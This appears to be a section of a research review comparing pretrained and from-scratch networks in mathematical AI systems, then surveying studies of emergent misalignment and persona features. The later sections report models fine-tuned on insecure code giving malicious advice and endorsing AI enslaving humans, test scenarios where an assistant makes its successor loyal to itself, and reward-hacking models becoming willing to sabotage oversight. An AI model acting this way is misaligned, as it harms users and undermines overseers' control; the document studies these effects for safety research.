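The rise from 27 to 38 has several causes, and Chervonyi and colleagues do not count pretraining among them. The most important was probably a richer notation, which also covers moving points and sums of angles or lengths. The first AlphaGeometry could express 33 of the 50 problems (66%), while AlphaGeometry 2 can express 44 (88%). I consider this change the most important because 8 of the 11 extra problems solved lie outside the original 30, and the first AlphaGeometry could not express most of those.

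The engine improved too. On a set of 25 hard problems, its average running time fell from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. It can also handle two points that have different names but turn out to be in the same place. To prove that the crossing point X of two lines, a and b, lies on a certain circle, it may be easier to add a new point X′ where line a meets the circle, which the network must still propose, and then prove that X′ lies on b. Both points are then on a and b, so they must be the same point, and X lies on the circle. The first engine could not make this argument because it required all points to be distinct.

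The training data also includes three times as many theorems, from diagrams up to twice the size. Half of the theorems need added points, compared with 9% before. Some of the networks are much larger than the first system's, and the input now includes facts that the engine has already deduced.

The pretrained network could have made a distinct contribution only to the last rise, from 38 to 42, which came from running several searches and networks together. More of the same search would probably not have achieved this, since neither a larger beam nor more proposals raised the score of a single search above 38. But the full system combines different search settings, network sizes and kinds of input as well as different starting weights, and Chervonyi and colleagues don't give its score without the pretrained network. That network therefore probably added four problems at most on this test,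 and may well have added fewer.

The 2024 announcement gives another reason to think that pretraining added little. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the past 25 years' problems, compared with 84% in the later paper. The figures for the first AlphaGeometry also differ by one point, 53% and 54%, so the gap probably comes from how the problems were counted. If "trained from scratch" described every network in the 2024 version, AlphaGeometry 2 had already reached about the same score without any pretrained weights.

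The full AlphaGeometry 2 system failed to solve eight problems. Six of them can't be expressed in its notation, so no network could have helped. The other two need advanced techniques that the engine lacks, though in principle the system could work around this by adding more points and writing longer proofs. These limits apply to all of AlphaGeometry 2's networks, whatever weights they started from.

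### Pretraining when geometry data is scarce

If the head start disappeared because geometry data was plentiful, pretraining should matter more when such data is scarce. The InternGeometry system provides some evidence. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) started from InternThinker-32B, an existing language model with 32 billion weights. They trained it on about 7,000 worked examples, then on about 6,000 generated problems that became harder as it improved. In this second stage, the model attempted each problem, and training reinforced the useful steps of successful proofs.

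InternGeometry solved 44 of the same 50 problems with 13,000 training examples, while AlphaGeometry 2 used 300 million. This suggests that a pretrained model needs far less geometry data. But the difference is smaller than these counts imply, because InternGeometry made several attempts at each generated problem and learned from all of them.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a network from scratch for comparison, and their system, InternGeometry, differs from AlphaGeometry 2 in many other ways. Its network is about ten times the size of AlphaGeometry 2's networks, which have 3.3 billion weights each. Each attempt allows up to 200 exchanges with the engine, and a problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. The network can add points and also have the engine prove intermediate statements. The engine has extra theorems, which may explain why InternGeometry solved the two problems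 that AlphaGeometry 2 could express but not solve. It failed on the six that AlphaGeometry 2 cannot express.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments gives indirect evidence of what the language model contributed. InternGeometry, unlike AlphaGeometry 2's networks, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before each action. It solved 35 problems when it could not propose intermediate statements, and 23 when they also removed the written reasoning. A model that has come to rely on written reasoning may do especially badly without it, so the drop of 12 doesn't directly measure the value of pretraining. Still, a network trained only on geometry notation could not have learned to write out plans in ordinary language.

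### What the pretrained network had seen

The comparison in AlphaGeometry 2 covers one kind of pretrained model, which Chervonyi and colleagues describe as specialised in mathematics and trained on public mathematics datasets. That puts it on step 3 of the scale. They don't say whether it was first trained on general web text, and they don't describe it as a chat assistant. They fine-tuned it only to continue geometry problems and proofs.

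The experiments measured how many problems the system solved, how well each network predicted proofs, and whether the networks proposed different points. These are measures of skill and variety, and none of them would reveal a persona. The networks never held a conversation or reviewed another AI system's work, and no problem gave them a reason to do worse than they could. We therefore can't tell from the tie whether the pretrained network brought in dispositions that the other one lacked. A better test would use a general model or a trained assistant, and would have to include situations where its dispositions could affect what it does.

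## Why have newer hybrids moved to general pretrained models?

Pretraining added little to AlphaGeometry 2, probably because a program could generate almost unlimited geometry theorems for training. Few fields have such a generator, and since 2022 Google DeepMind's hybrids for other problems have moved up the five-step scale toward general pretrained models.

| System | Year | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
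| AlphaTensor | 2022 | Network trained from scratch on random examples and its own games | 2 |
| AlphaProof | 2024 | Network pretrained on code and mathematics | 3 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 5 |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 |

AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus belong on step 5 because they direct Gemini through written instructions, which base models follow badly.

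### Matrix multiplication with each kind of network

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices and 64 for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2×2 case with 7, by multiplying sums of entries and reusing the results. Two of his seven products are

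p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding them cancels a₁₁b₂₂ and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the answer. Each product is also used in one other entry. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that records which products of matrix entries belong in which part of the answer. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player wins when only zeros remain. The number of moves equals the number of multiplications, so a shorter game gives a faster algorithm. Because the arithmetic is exact, reaching zero also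 proves that the algorithm is correct. In most cases of interest, each turn offers more than a trillion possible moves, and the neural network in their system, AlphaTensor, learned which ones to search.

AlphaTensor's network started from random weights and trained for about a week. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million training examples by picking moves at random and adding up their effects, which gives a table that those moves solve. AlphaGeometry's data generator also built its problems around their answers. AlphaTensor's network learned from its own games as well, and training on both sources worked much better than training on either alone.

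AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in modulo-2 arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it did not beat 49 for that size, though it found over 14,000 non-equivalent ways to reach 49. It did reduce the count for other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix.

AlphaEvolve has no network trained for this game. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the user supplies a program for Gemini to improve and a function that scores the new versions. For matrix multiplication, Gemini improved a search algorithm, which then found the multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

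In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) converted that method into one that needs only fractions and works in every kind of arithmetic except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result earlier. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the figure for modulo-2 arithmetic is still AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications. So the narrow network and the general model each led to a 4×4 method that the other had not found.

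This was not a controlled comparison, because AlphaEvolve came three years later and could search for methods that AlphaTensor could not. Fawzi and colleagues had to fix a list of allowed coefficients in advance, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and they acknowledge that this could make the system miss good methods. A list of whole numbers excludes any method that uses complex numbers, however good the network is.

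The difference in the range of problems they can handle is clearer. AlphaTensor can handle other operations that fit the same kind of table. For example, it led to a method that uses about half the usual multiplications to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded it for finding algorithms that run fast on particular chips. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions a program can score. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified a circuit in one of its chips. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find new structures for complexity theory, the study of how hard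 problems are to compute. By July 2026 AlphaEvolve was on sale to Google Cloud customers, who can run it on their own code.

An OpenAI model has since gone much further in theory. When a method for small blocks is applied repeatedly, the work grows as a power of the matrix size n, about 2.778 for AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications and 2.7925 for 48. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes an OpenAI method with a power of 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI presented a follow-up proof that no method can do better. So far a computer has checked only part of that proof, and outside mathematicians have yet to review it.

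According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), an unreleased internal model wrote most of this work. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research questions, and the selected results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the collection's main results have formal versions for a checker, so the model produced much of the collection without a checker. The 2.25 result concerns how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and won't speed up today's chips, whereas Fawzi and colleagues were looking for methods that are practical at moderate sizes.

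### AlphaProof: a specialist that needed Gemini's help

AlphaProof works on step 3 of the scale. Its network reads an unfinished Lean proof and suggests tactics, which are short commands that each carry out a step. It also estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), the network has 3 billion weights, and its training has four stages:

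1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times.
2. It learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. Each example pairs an unfinished proof with the tactic that its author used next.
3. The fine-tuned Gemini model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, turned its million or so problems into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each in many ways.
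4. The network practised on those statements by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens what worked. Lean decided which attempts had succeeded.

The human examples contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics and cover many branches of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues consider pretraining essential for learning from so little data. AlphaGeometry's network, by contrast, had 100 million examples in one narrow notation and could learn everything from them.

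AlphaProof could practise on Gemini's translations even when they were inaccurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that it could try to prove or disprove. On 50 olympiad problems, Gemini's first translation was right 60% of the time. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted went into the network's further training. Gemini's translations thus determined much of what the network practised on, but the network did not learn by copying Gemini's reasoning.

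AlphaProof also used Gemini while solving problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions with this property". Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For the hardest problems, Gemini also wrote variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these before trying the original again. This training took two to three days during the contest for each problem solved. The system that competed therefore already included a general model, although AlphaProof's own network was on step 3.

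AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. Together with AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem, this earned a silver medallist's score. On a larger set of past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing on one TPU, Google's own AI chip, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem. With the most computing, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues.

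Building this specialist took about 180,000 TPU-days, 100,000 for the translation and 80,000 for the reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues consider that much compute beyond the reach of most academic groups.

### AlphaProof Nexus: a general model in a loop with Lean

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, a system built for open research problems. The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a temporary gap, which the system must replace with a complete proof. The user can add hints in ordinary language.

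They built four versions, or agents. In all of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the proofs.

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares and ranks drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

Agent A runs Gemini in a simple loop. Gemini reasons about the problem, edits the file, and gets back any error messages from Lean. It keeps editing until the session ends. If gaps remain, it writes a comment on what it has learned, and a new session continues from there. Several copies can work in parallel without sharing anything. A separate program checks that the final proof is complete and that Gemini has not changed the theorem or added an assumption.

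In agent B, Gemini can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof is useful because it shows that the plan relied on something false.

Agent C keeps a shared pool of drafts, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. AlphaEvolve can score each program, but checking a proof only shows whether it is complete, not which unfinished draft is closest. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks drafts seven at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are. The system turns these rankings into chess-style ratings and mostly builds on the highest-rated drafts. Agent D combines the pool with AlphaProof.

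Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 problems then available in Lean from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, excluding the money spent on the 344 failures. The nine solutions come from seven entries in the catalogue, since two entries have two parts each, and one is a variant that Erdős did not pose. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

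Problem 125 gives an idea of the difficulty. Let S be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let T be the set whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a member of S and a member of T make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

Agent D proved that they do not. Some large powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal, so the proof uses a pair that are both close to some number M and divides the number line into blocks of length M. The lower digits of a number in S add up to at most about M/2, and those of a number in T to at most about M/3. The sums can therefore reach only about the first five sixths of any block. The higher digits determine which blocks contain sums, and these blocks follow the same pattern as the original sums. Each repetition on a larger scale removes roughly another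 sixth, so the share of numbers that are sums shrinks towards zero.

### What the four agents cost, and what made the difference

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the nine problems that agent D had solved. They gave agents A and B 100 single-copy attempts per problem, which they grouped to simulate teams of up to ten. Agents C and D had 10 attempts, each with ten copies.

Agent A solved all nine problems. Of the six in the main comparison, A and B did about equally well on four, and B was more efficient on the other two. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 138 and 125, but roughly half as cost-efficient on the rest. Including the roughly $60 per problem for calling AlphaProof would not change the ranking beyond the margin of error.

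The researchers had not expected the basic agent to do so well. When they planned the project, simple loops performed poorly on competition problems, so they chose agent D for the large run. They attribute the improvement to better language models and Lean's feedback, and they see a shift "from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops".

Their other tests support the view that the strength of the general model made the difference. When they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic loop with either of two smaller Gemini models, the loop solved none of the nine problems. Adding AlphaProof to one of the smaller models did not help, and AlphaProof alone also solved none.

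The comparison has two weaknesses. First, AlphaProof ran only in its lower-compute search mode, without the extra training on problem variants that it used at the olympiad. That training had raised its score on past olympiad problems from 43.7% to 58.3%, so AlphaProof might have solved at least one problem here with it. Second, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the agents only on problems that agent D had already solved, which leaves out any that D could not solve but agent A or a more specialised system could have. The results show that the basic agent could repeat D's successes, but not how many of the 353 problems it would have solved if it had been run on all of them.

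### Why teams choose general models

A general model saves the work of producing training data for each new field. AlphaGeometry needed a program that invents theorems, AlphaTensor needed random examples of its game, and AlphaProof needed 80 million translated statements. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone would cost around $4 million at the TPU price Tsoukalas and colleagues used, about $2.20 an hour. A team that uses AlphaEvolve has to write only a starting program and a scoring function. Training Gemini was also expensive, but that money has already been spent, and the model has thousands of other uses.

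General models also apply knowledge from many fields to one problem. In the first part of Erdős problem 12, agent D combined a classical theorem about remainders with a construction of sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. In optimisation, it proved that a known algorithm converges faster than earlier proofs had shown, and chose the algorithm's step sizes while writing the proof. A network trained on one kind of puzzle would have needed training data that included all of these ideas.

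Another advantage is that Gemini can read a problem as a mathematician would write it, along with background notes or a research paper. Tsoukalas and colleagues used it to pick 500 suitable conjectures from the encyclopedia's 2,649 and translate them into Lean. AlphaTensor's network takes tables of numbers as input and cannot use a written hint.

Finally, a team can upgrade the hybrid by changing the model. Google DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve's results improved when the underlying model was better. FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind that evolved short functions, gained nothing from larger models.

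When a hybrid uses a general model, the range of problems it can handle depends mainly on its checker. AlphaEvolve can't take on tasks that need experiments done by hand, because no program can score them. AlphaProof Nexus has mostly succeeded in areas such as number theory and combinatorics, where Lean's library is well developed. A general model brings biases along with its mathematical skill, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents inherit these biases.

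### Can a network learn every skill from narrow data?

A team may want a narrow network anyway, because it is smaller and easier to inspect. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether some narrow skills can be learned only with broader training.

Their task uses strings of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, the network must tell whether a particular group of four digits contains an odd or even number of ones. In the combined task, it must do the same for all 16 digits. This is extremely hard to learn directly, because changing any one digit changes the answer, so knowing only some of the digits gives no clue. It becomes much easier once the network can do the simple tasks, since it then only has to combine four results.

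Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they added the simple tasks to the training data, 27 of 40 learned the combined task within the same limit, usually after fewer than 200 million examples. So a network can fail to learn a narrow skill even from billions of examples of that skill alone.

This supports general pretraining less than it may seem to, because the "broad" data in the experiment consisted of easier parts of the same task, which a narrow dataset can also include. AlphaGeometry's dataset, for example, included many short proofs and pure deductions. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They also point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

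They also compared three ways of making a small network that predicts Python code: training it from scratch, training it to copy the outputs of a larger model, and pruning a general model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, by deleting parts of it and then training the rest on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, pruning worked best by a wide margin. This fits the geometry results, where a pretrained network had an advantage that disappeared only after a huge amount of training. A team with limited data and access to a general model has good reason to start from that model.

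A pruned model is smaller than the general pretrained model it came from, but it still has the same origin. Deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that its Python skills are not stored in a separate place. In their small networks, Michaud and colleagues often found that a skill they had tried to remove partly returned after a little retraining, though an extra penalty during training could prevent this. They did not test what else the pruned Llama could still do. A hybrid that uses a pruned model therefore belongs on step 4 of the scale with the original model, not on step 2 with AlphaGeometry.

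### Where training from scratch still works well

Olympiad geometry is one field in which networks trained on synthetic data remain competitive. AlphaGeometry 2, whose networks mostly started from random weights, solved only two fewer problems than InternGeometry, which uses a much larger pretrained model. Hubert and colleagues used AlphaGeometry 2 for olympiad geometry because Lean's library did not cover the subject well enough.

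Multiplying small matrices in modulo-2 arithmetic is another, since AlphaTensor's 4×4 method from 2022 was still the best known in July 2026. In both fields, a few exact rules define the whole problem, a program can make millions of examples by starting from the answers, and a computer can check every result. Most of the Erdős problems meet only the last of these conditions. Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, but nobody knows how to generate millions of examples that would teach a network the ideas needed to solve a particular open problem.

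## Does a pretrained component bring a persona into the hybrid?

A hybrid that uses Gemini includes whatever characters Gemini learned to imitate from human writing. Whether this matters for safety depends on three separate claims:

1. Pretraining stores personas in a model's weights.
2. Later training can activate one of them, even when nobody intends it.
3. An active persona changes what the component proposes.

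Experiments on ordinary language models support the first two claims fairly well. There is much less evidence for the third.

### How pretraining stores personas

Web text comes from millions of authors, so a model predicts it better if it can tell what kind of person is writing. A question about chest pain gets one answer from a doctor and another from a prankster. In principle, the best prediction is a weighted average over every kind of speaker, s, who might have written the text:

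P(next word) = Σₛ P(s) · P(next word | s),

where all the probabilities also depend on the text so far. A network doesn't contain this formula, but training on varied text pushes it towards behaving as if it did. Each kind of speaker that it can imitate is a persona.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI shapes the persona of an AI assistant. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed most mentions of AI, along with about 9% of the data. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by language models, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

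The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column covers situations for which the researchers had generated no synthetic documents.

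| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices | Bad choices, situations without synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on text about AI affects how it acts when told that it is an AI. Examples of AI behaving well had a much larger effect than examples of it behaving badly, and the effect extended to new situations and partly persisted after assistant training. After identical assistant training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples.

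After assistant training, however, the model pretrained with extra stories about badly behaved AI did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Still, this controlled experiment shows that pretraining text can affect a model's later dispositions.

### How narrow training activates one

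Further training could replace an assistant's default persona with a worse one. This can happen by accident, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer was code with a security hole, and none of the answers mentioned the hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

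On eight open-ended questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another language model scored the answers, excluding incoherent ones. The rates depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

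Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with the user explicitly asking for it, for example for a security class. Neither group became misaligned in a similar way. The second result shows that the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

The formula for predicting text helps explain why. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is playing a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to leave an unexplained security hole. Two training examples with such holes make the odds about even. If the user asked for the hole, a careful programmer would also have written it, so the odds hardly move. The numbers are made up, and fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps instead of calculating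 odds. But the calculation shows how training on code could affect answers on every subject, because the same persona gives them all.

The effect does not require assistant training. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model from Alibaba that specialises in code. After fine-tuning, the model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a request to program a small web application. The version fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the version fine-tuned on secure code did not.

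The rate was even higher than for the assistant version of the same model, but that comparison is unreliable because some answers count as both insecure code and misalignment, such as a web page with the pop-up message "join my cult". The result still shows that assistant training is not the only source of emergent misalignment. A hybrid built on a base model, on step 4 of the scale, could therefore be affected too.

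### The features behind the effect

When a network reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A particular direction in these numbers can stand for a concept, and researchers call such a direction a feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features that changed when GPT-4o became misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million of them. They proceeded in four steps:

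1. They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and measured how active each feature was.
2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the answers improved. Researchers call this steering.
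4. They examined the texts that activated the most effective features.

Of the ten features that stood out, Wang and colleagues named the strongest one "toxic persona" because it activates mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

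Wang and colleagues think that the model learns many personas in pretraining, some of them bad. Harmful fine-tuning strengthens a bad one because that makes the harmful answers in the training data easier to predict. The persona then affects the model's answers on other subjects. They saw the same kind of spread when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. That model's written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" character.

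Nadaf provides evidence that the persona exists before the harmful training. He took a model with 14 billion weights that had not been misaligned and gave it the same answer twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected only the change in the described speaker. The directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code and sport.

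Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the removal may have blocked more than the persona. And because the model was already an assistant, the experiment can't show that the persona came from pretraining.

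Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, come closer to showing this. They took a persona direction from a misaligned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and added it to the activations of another version that shared only its pretraining. In one test, adding a direction from a fine-tuned assistant to the base model made 2.83% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

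That effect is small, and they had to leave out one training run because it gave too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. The transplant also failed in the unmodified assistant version, which gave no misaligned answers in 800, though a persona direction calculated in another way raised its rate to 11.5%. Even so, a direction from one model would be very unlikely to work in the other unless the two had something relevant in common, and they shared only pretraining. Because modern pretraining data may already include text that other assistants wrote, Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the persona predates assistant training.

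### Which texts the personas come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the kinds of documents behind these features. They first found 25 features that cause misalignment in four open models. In the largest, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features.

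The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse. Many came from opinion blogs or fan pages about fictional characters. Some features responded more to a style, such as mockery or cynical criticism, than to a subject.

Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, and often just made the models incoherent. But when Vetter and colleagues had a language model turn the same material into questions and answers, training on those did cause it. Gemma 3 then gave 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers came from random documents. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teaching the model a new one.

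The developers have not published the four models' training data, so the study used the million documents as a stand-in. It shows that such documents activate the features, but not that the models learned the features from them.

Text about AI doesn't seem to be necessary for a model to develop a bad persona. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on almost no text about AI. Its training data still contained many human villains. Building a pretrained component without such personas would therefore require removing much more than discussions of AI.

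### Why the method of fine-tuning matters

Harmful data does not always activate a persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared two ways of fine-tuning the same model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights that can change the model in only a limited number of ways. Many developers prefer LoRA because it uses fewer computing resources. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B.

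| Training data | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment in four of five runs with the low-rank method, while misalignment stayed near zero in all five runs with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model still learned to write insecure code. With the low-rank method, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with the smallest addition to 1.3% with the largest.

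Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small addition has too little room to learn writing insecure code as a separate skill. Strengthening an existing bad persona takes less room and achieves part of the same result. In their account, full fine-tuning has room for the separate skill and doesn't need the persona. They suggest that harmful medical advice is already so close to the persona's behavior that both methods strengthen it. This explanation fits their results, but they describe it as a proposal, and their direct measure of closeness was weak.

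The persona is also hard to remove by simple means. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28%. They attribute the rise to the training compensating by strengthening the persona further. Misaligned answers fell in Nadaf's experiment, but he used a smaller model and deleted the directions instead of pushing against them.

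Full fine-tuning may be less safe in other models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that under full fine-tuning, a trained behaviour spreads to other subjects roughly in proportion to how well the model learns it, after a standard rescaling of the rates. The relationship was similar across model families and sizes. Training only the last three layers could teach the behaviour without the unsafe spread. A hybrid's designers shouldn't rely on the contrast Drake and Eberstadt found, because they tested it almost entirely in one model family.

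For a component trained heavily on one technical subject, the data probably matters more than the method. A malicious persona would not help AlphaGeometry 2's pretrained network predict correct proofs, so training on those proofs should not strengthen one. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, training on good medical advice left misalignment at 1% or less with either method.

The risk is greater when training rewards answers that only look right. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. A team that trains its component against a scoring program with loopholes could get a similar result. Lean should make this less likely because its checks are much harder to exploit.

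### Whether technical training erases a persona or hides it

A persona that training leaves inactive may still be in the weights, and a small amount of bad data might bring it back. A later mistake can't bring back a persona that training has erased.

Bad behaviour itself is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. A component that goes through long training on correct technical data would therefore probably lose a bad persona quickly, even one that was already active.

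But the ease of reversal suggests that retraining mostly hid the persona rather than erasing it. The original GPT-4o also gave no misaligned answers, yet steering it with the toxic persona feature produced them immediately. Retraining probably returned the model to that state, in which the persona is present but inactive. The model retrained on health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment without undoing what the model had learned. Nadaf tried to delete the disposition by editing the weights after harmful training, but three different edits left it in place.

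Tice and colleagues ran the test closest to long technical training. After assistant training, they fine-tuned their four models on nearly two million harmless conversations, totaling 728 million tokens, that covered multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same, so the differences that came from pretraining remained and the higher rates of the base models did not return.

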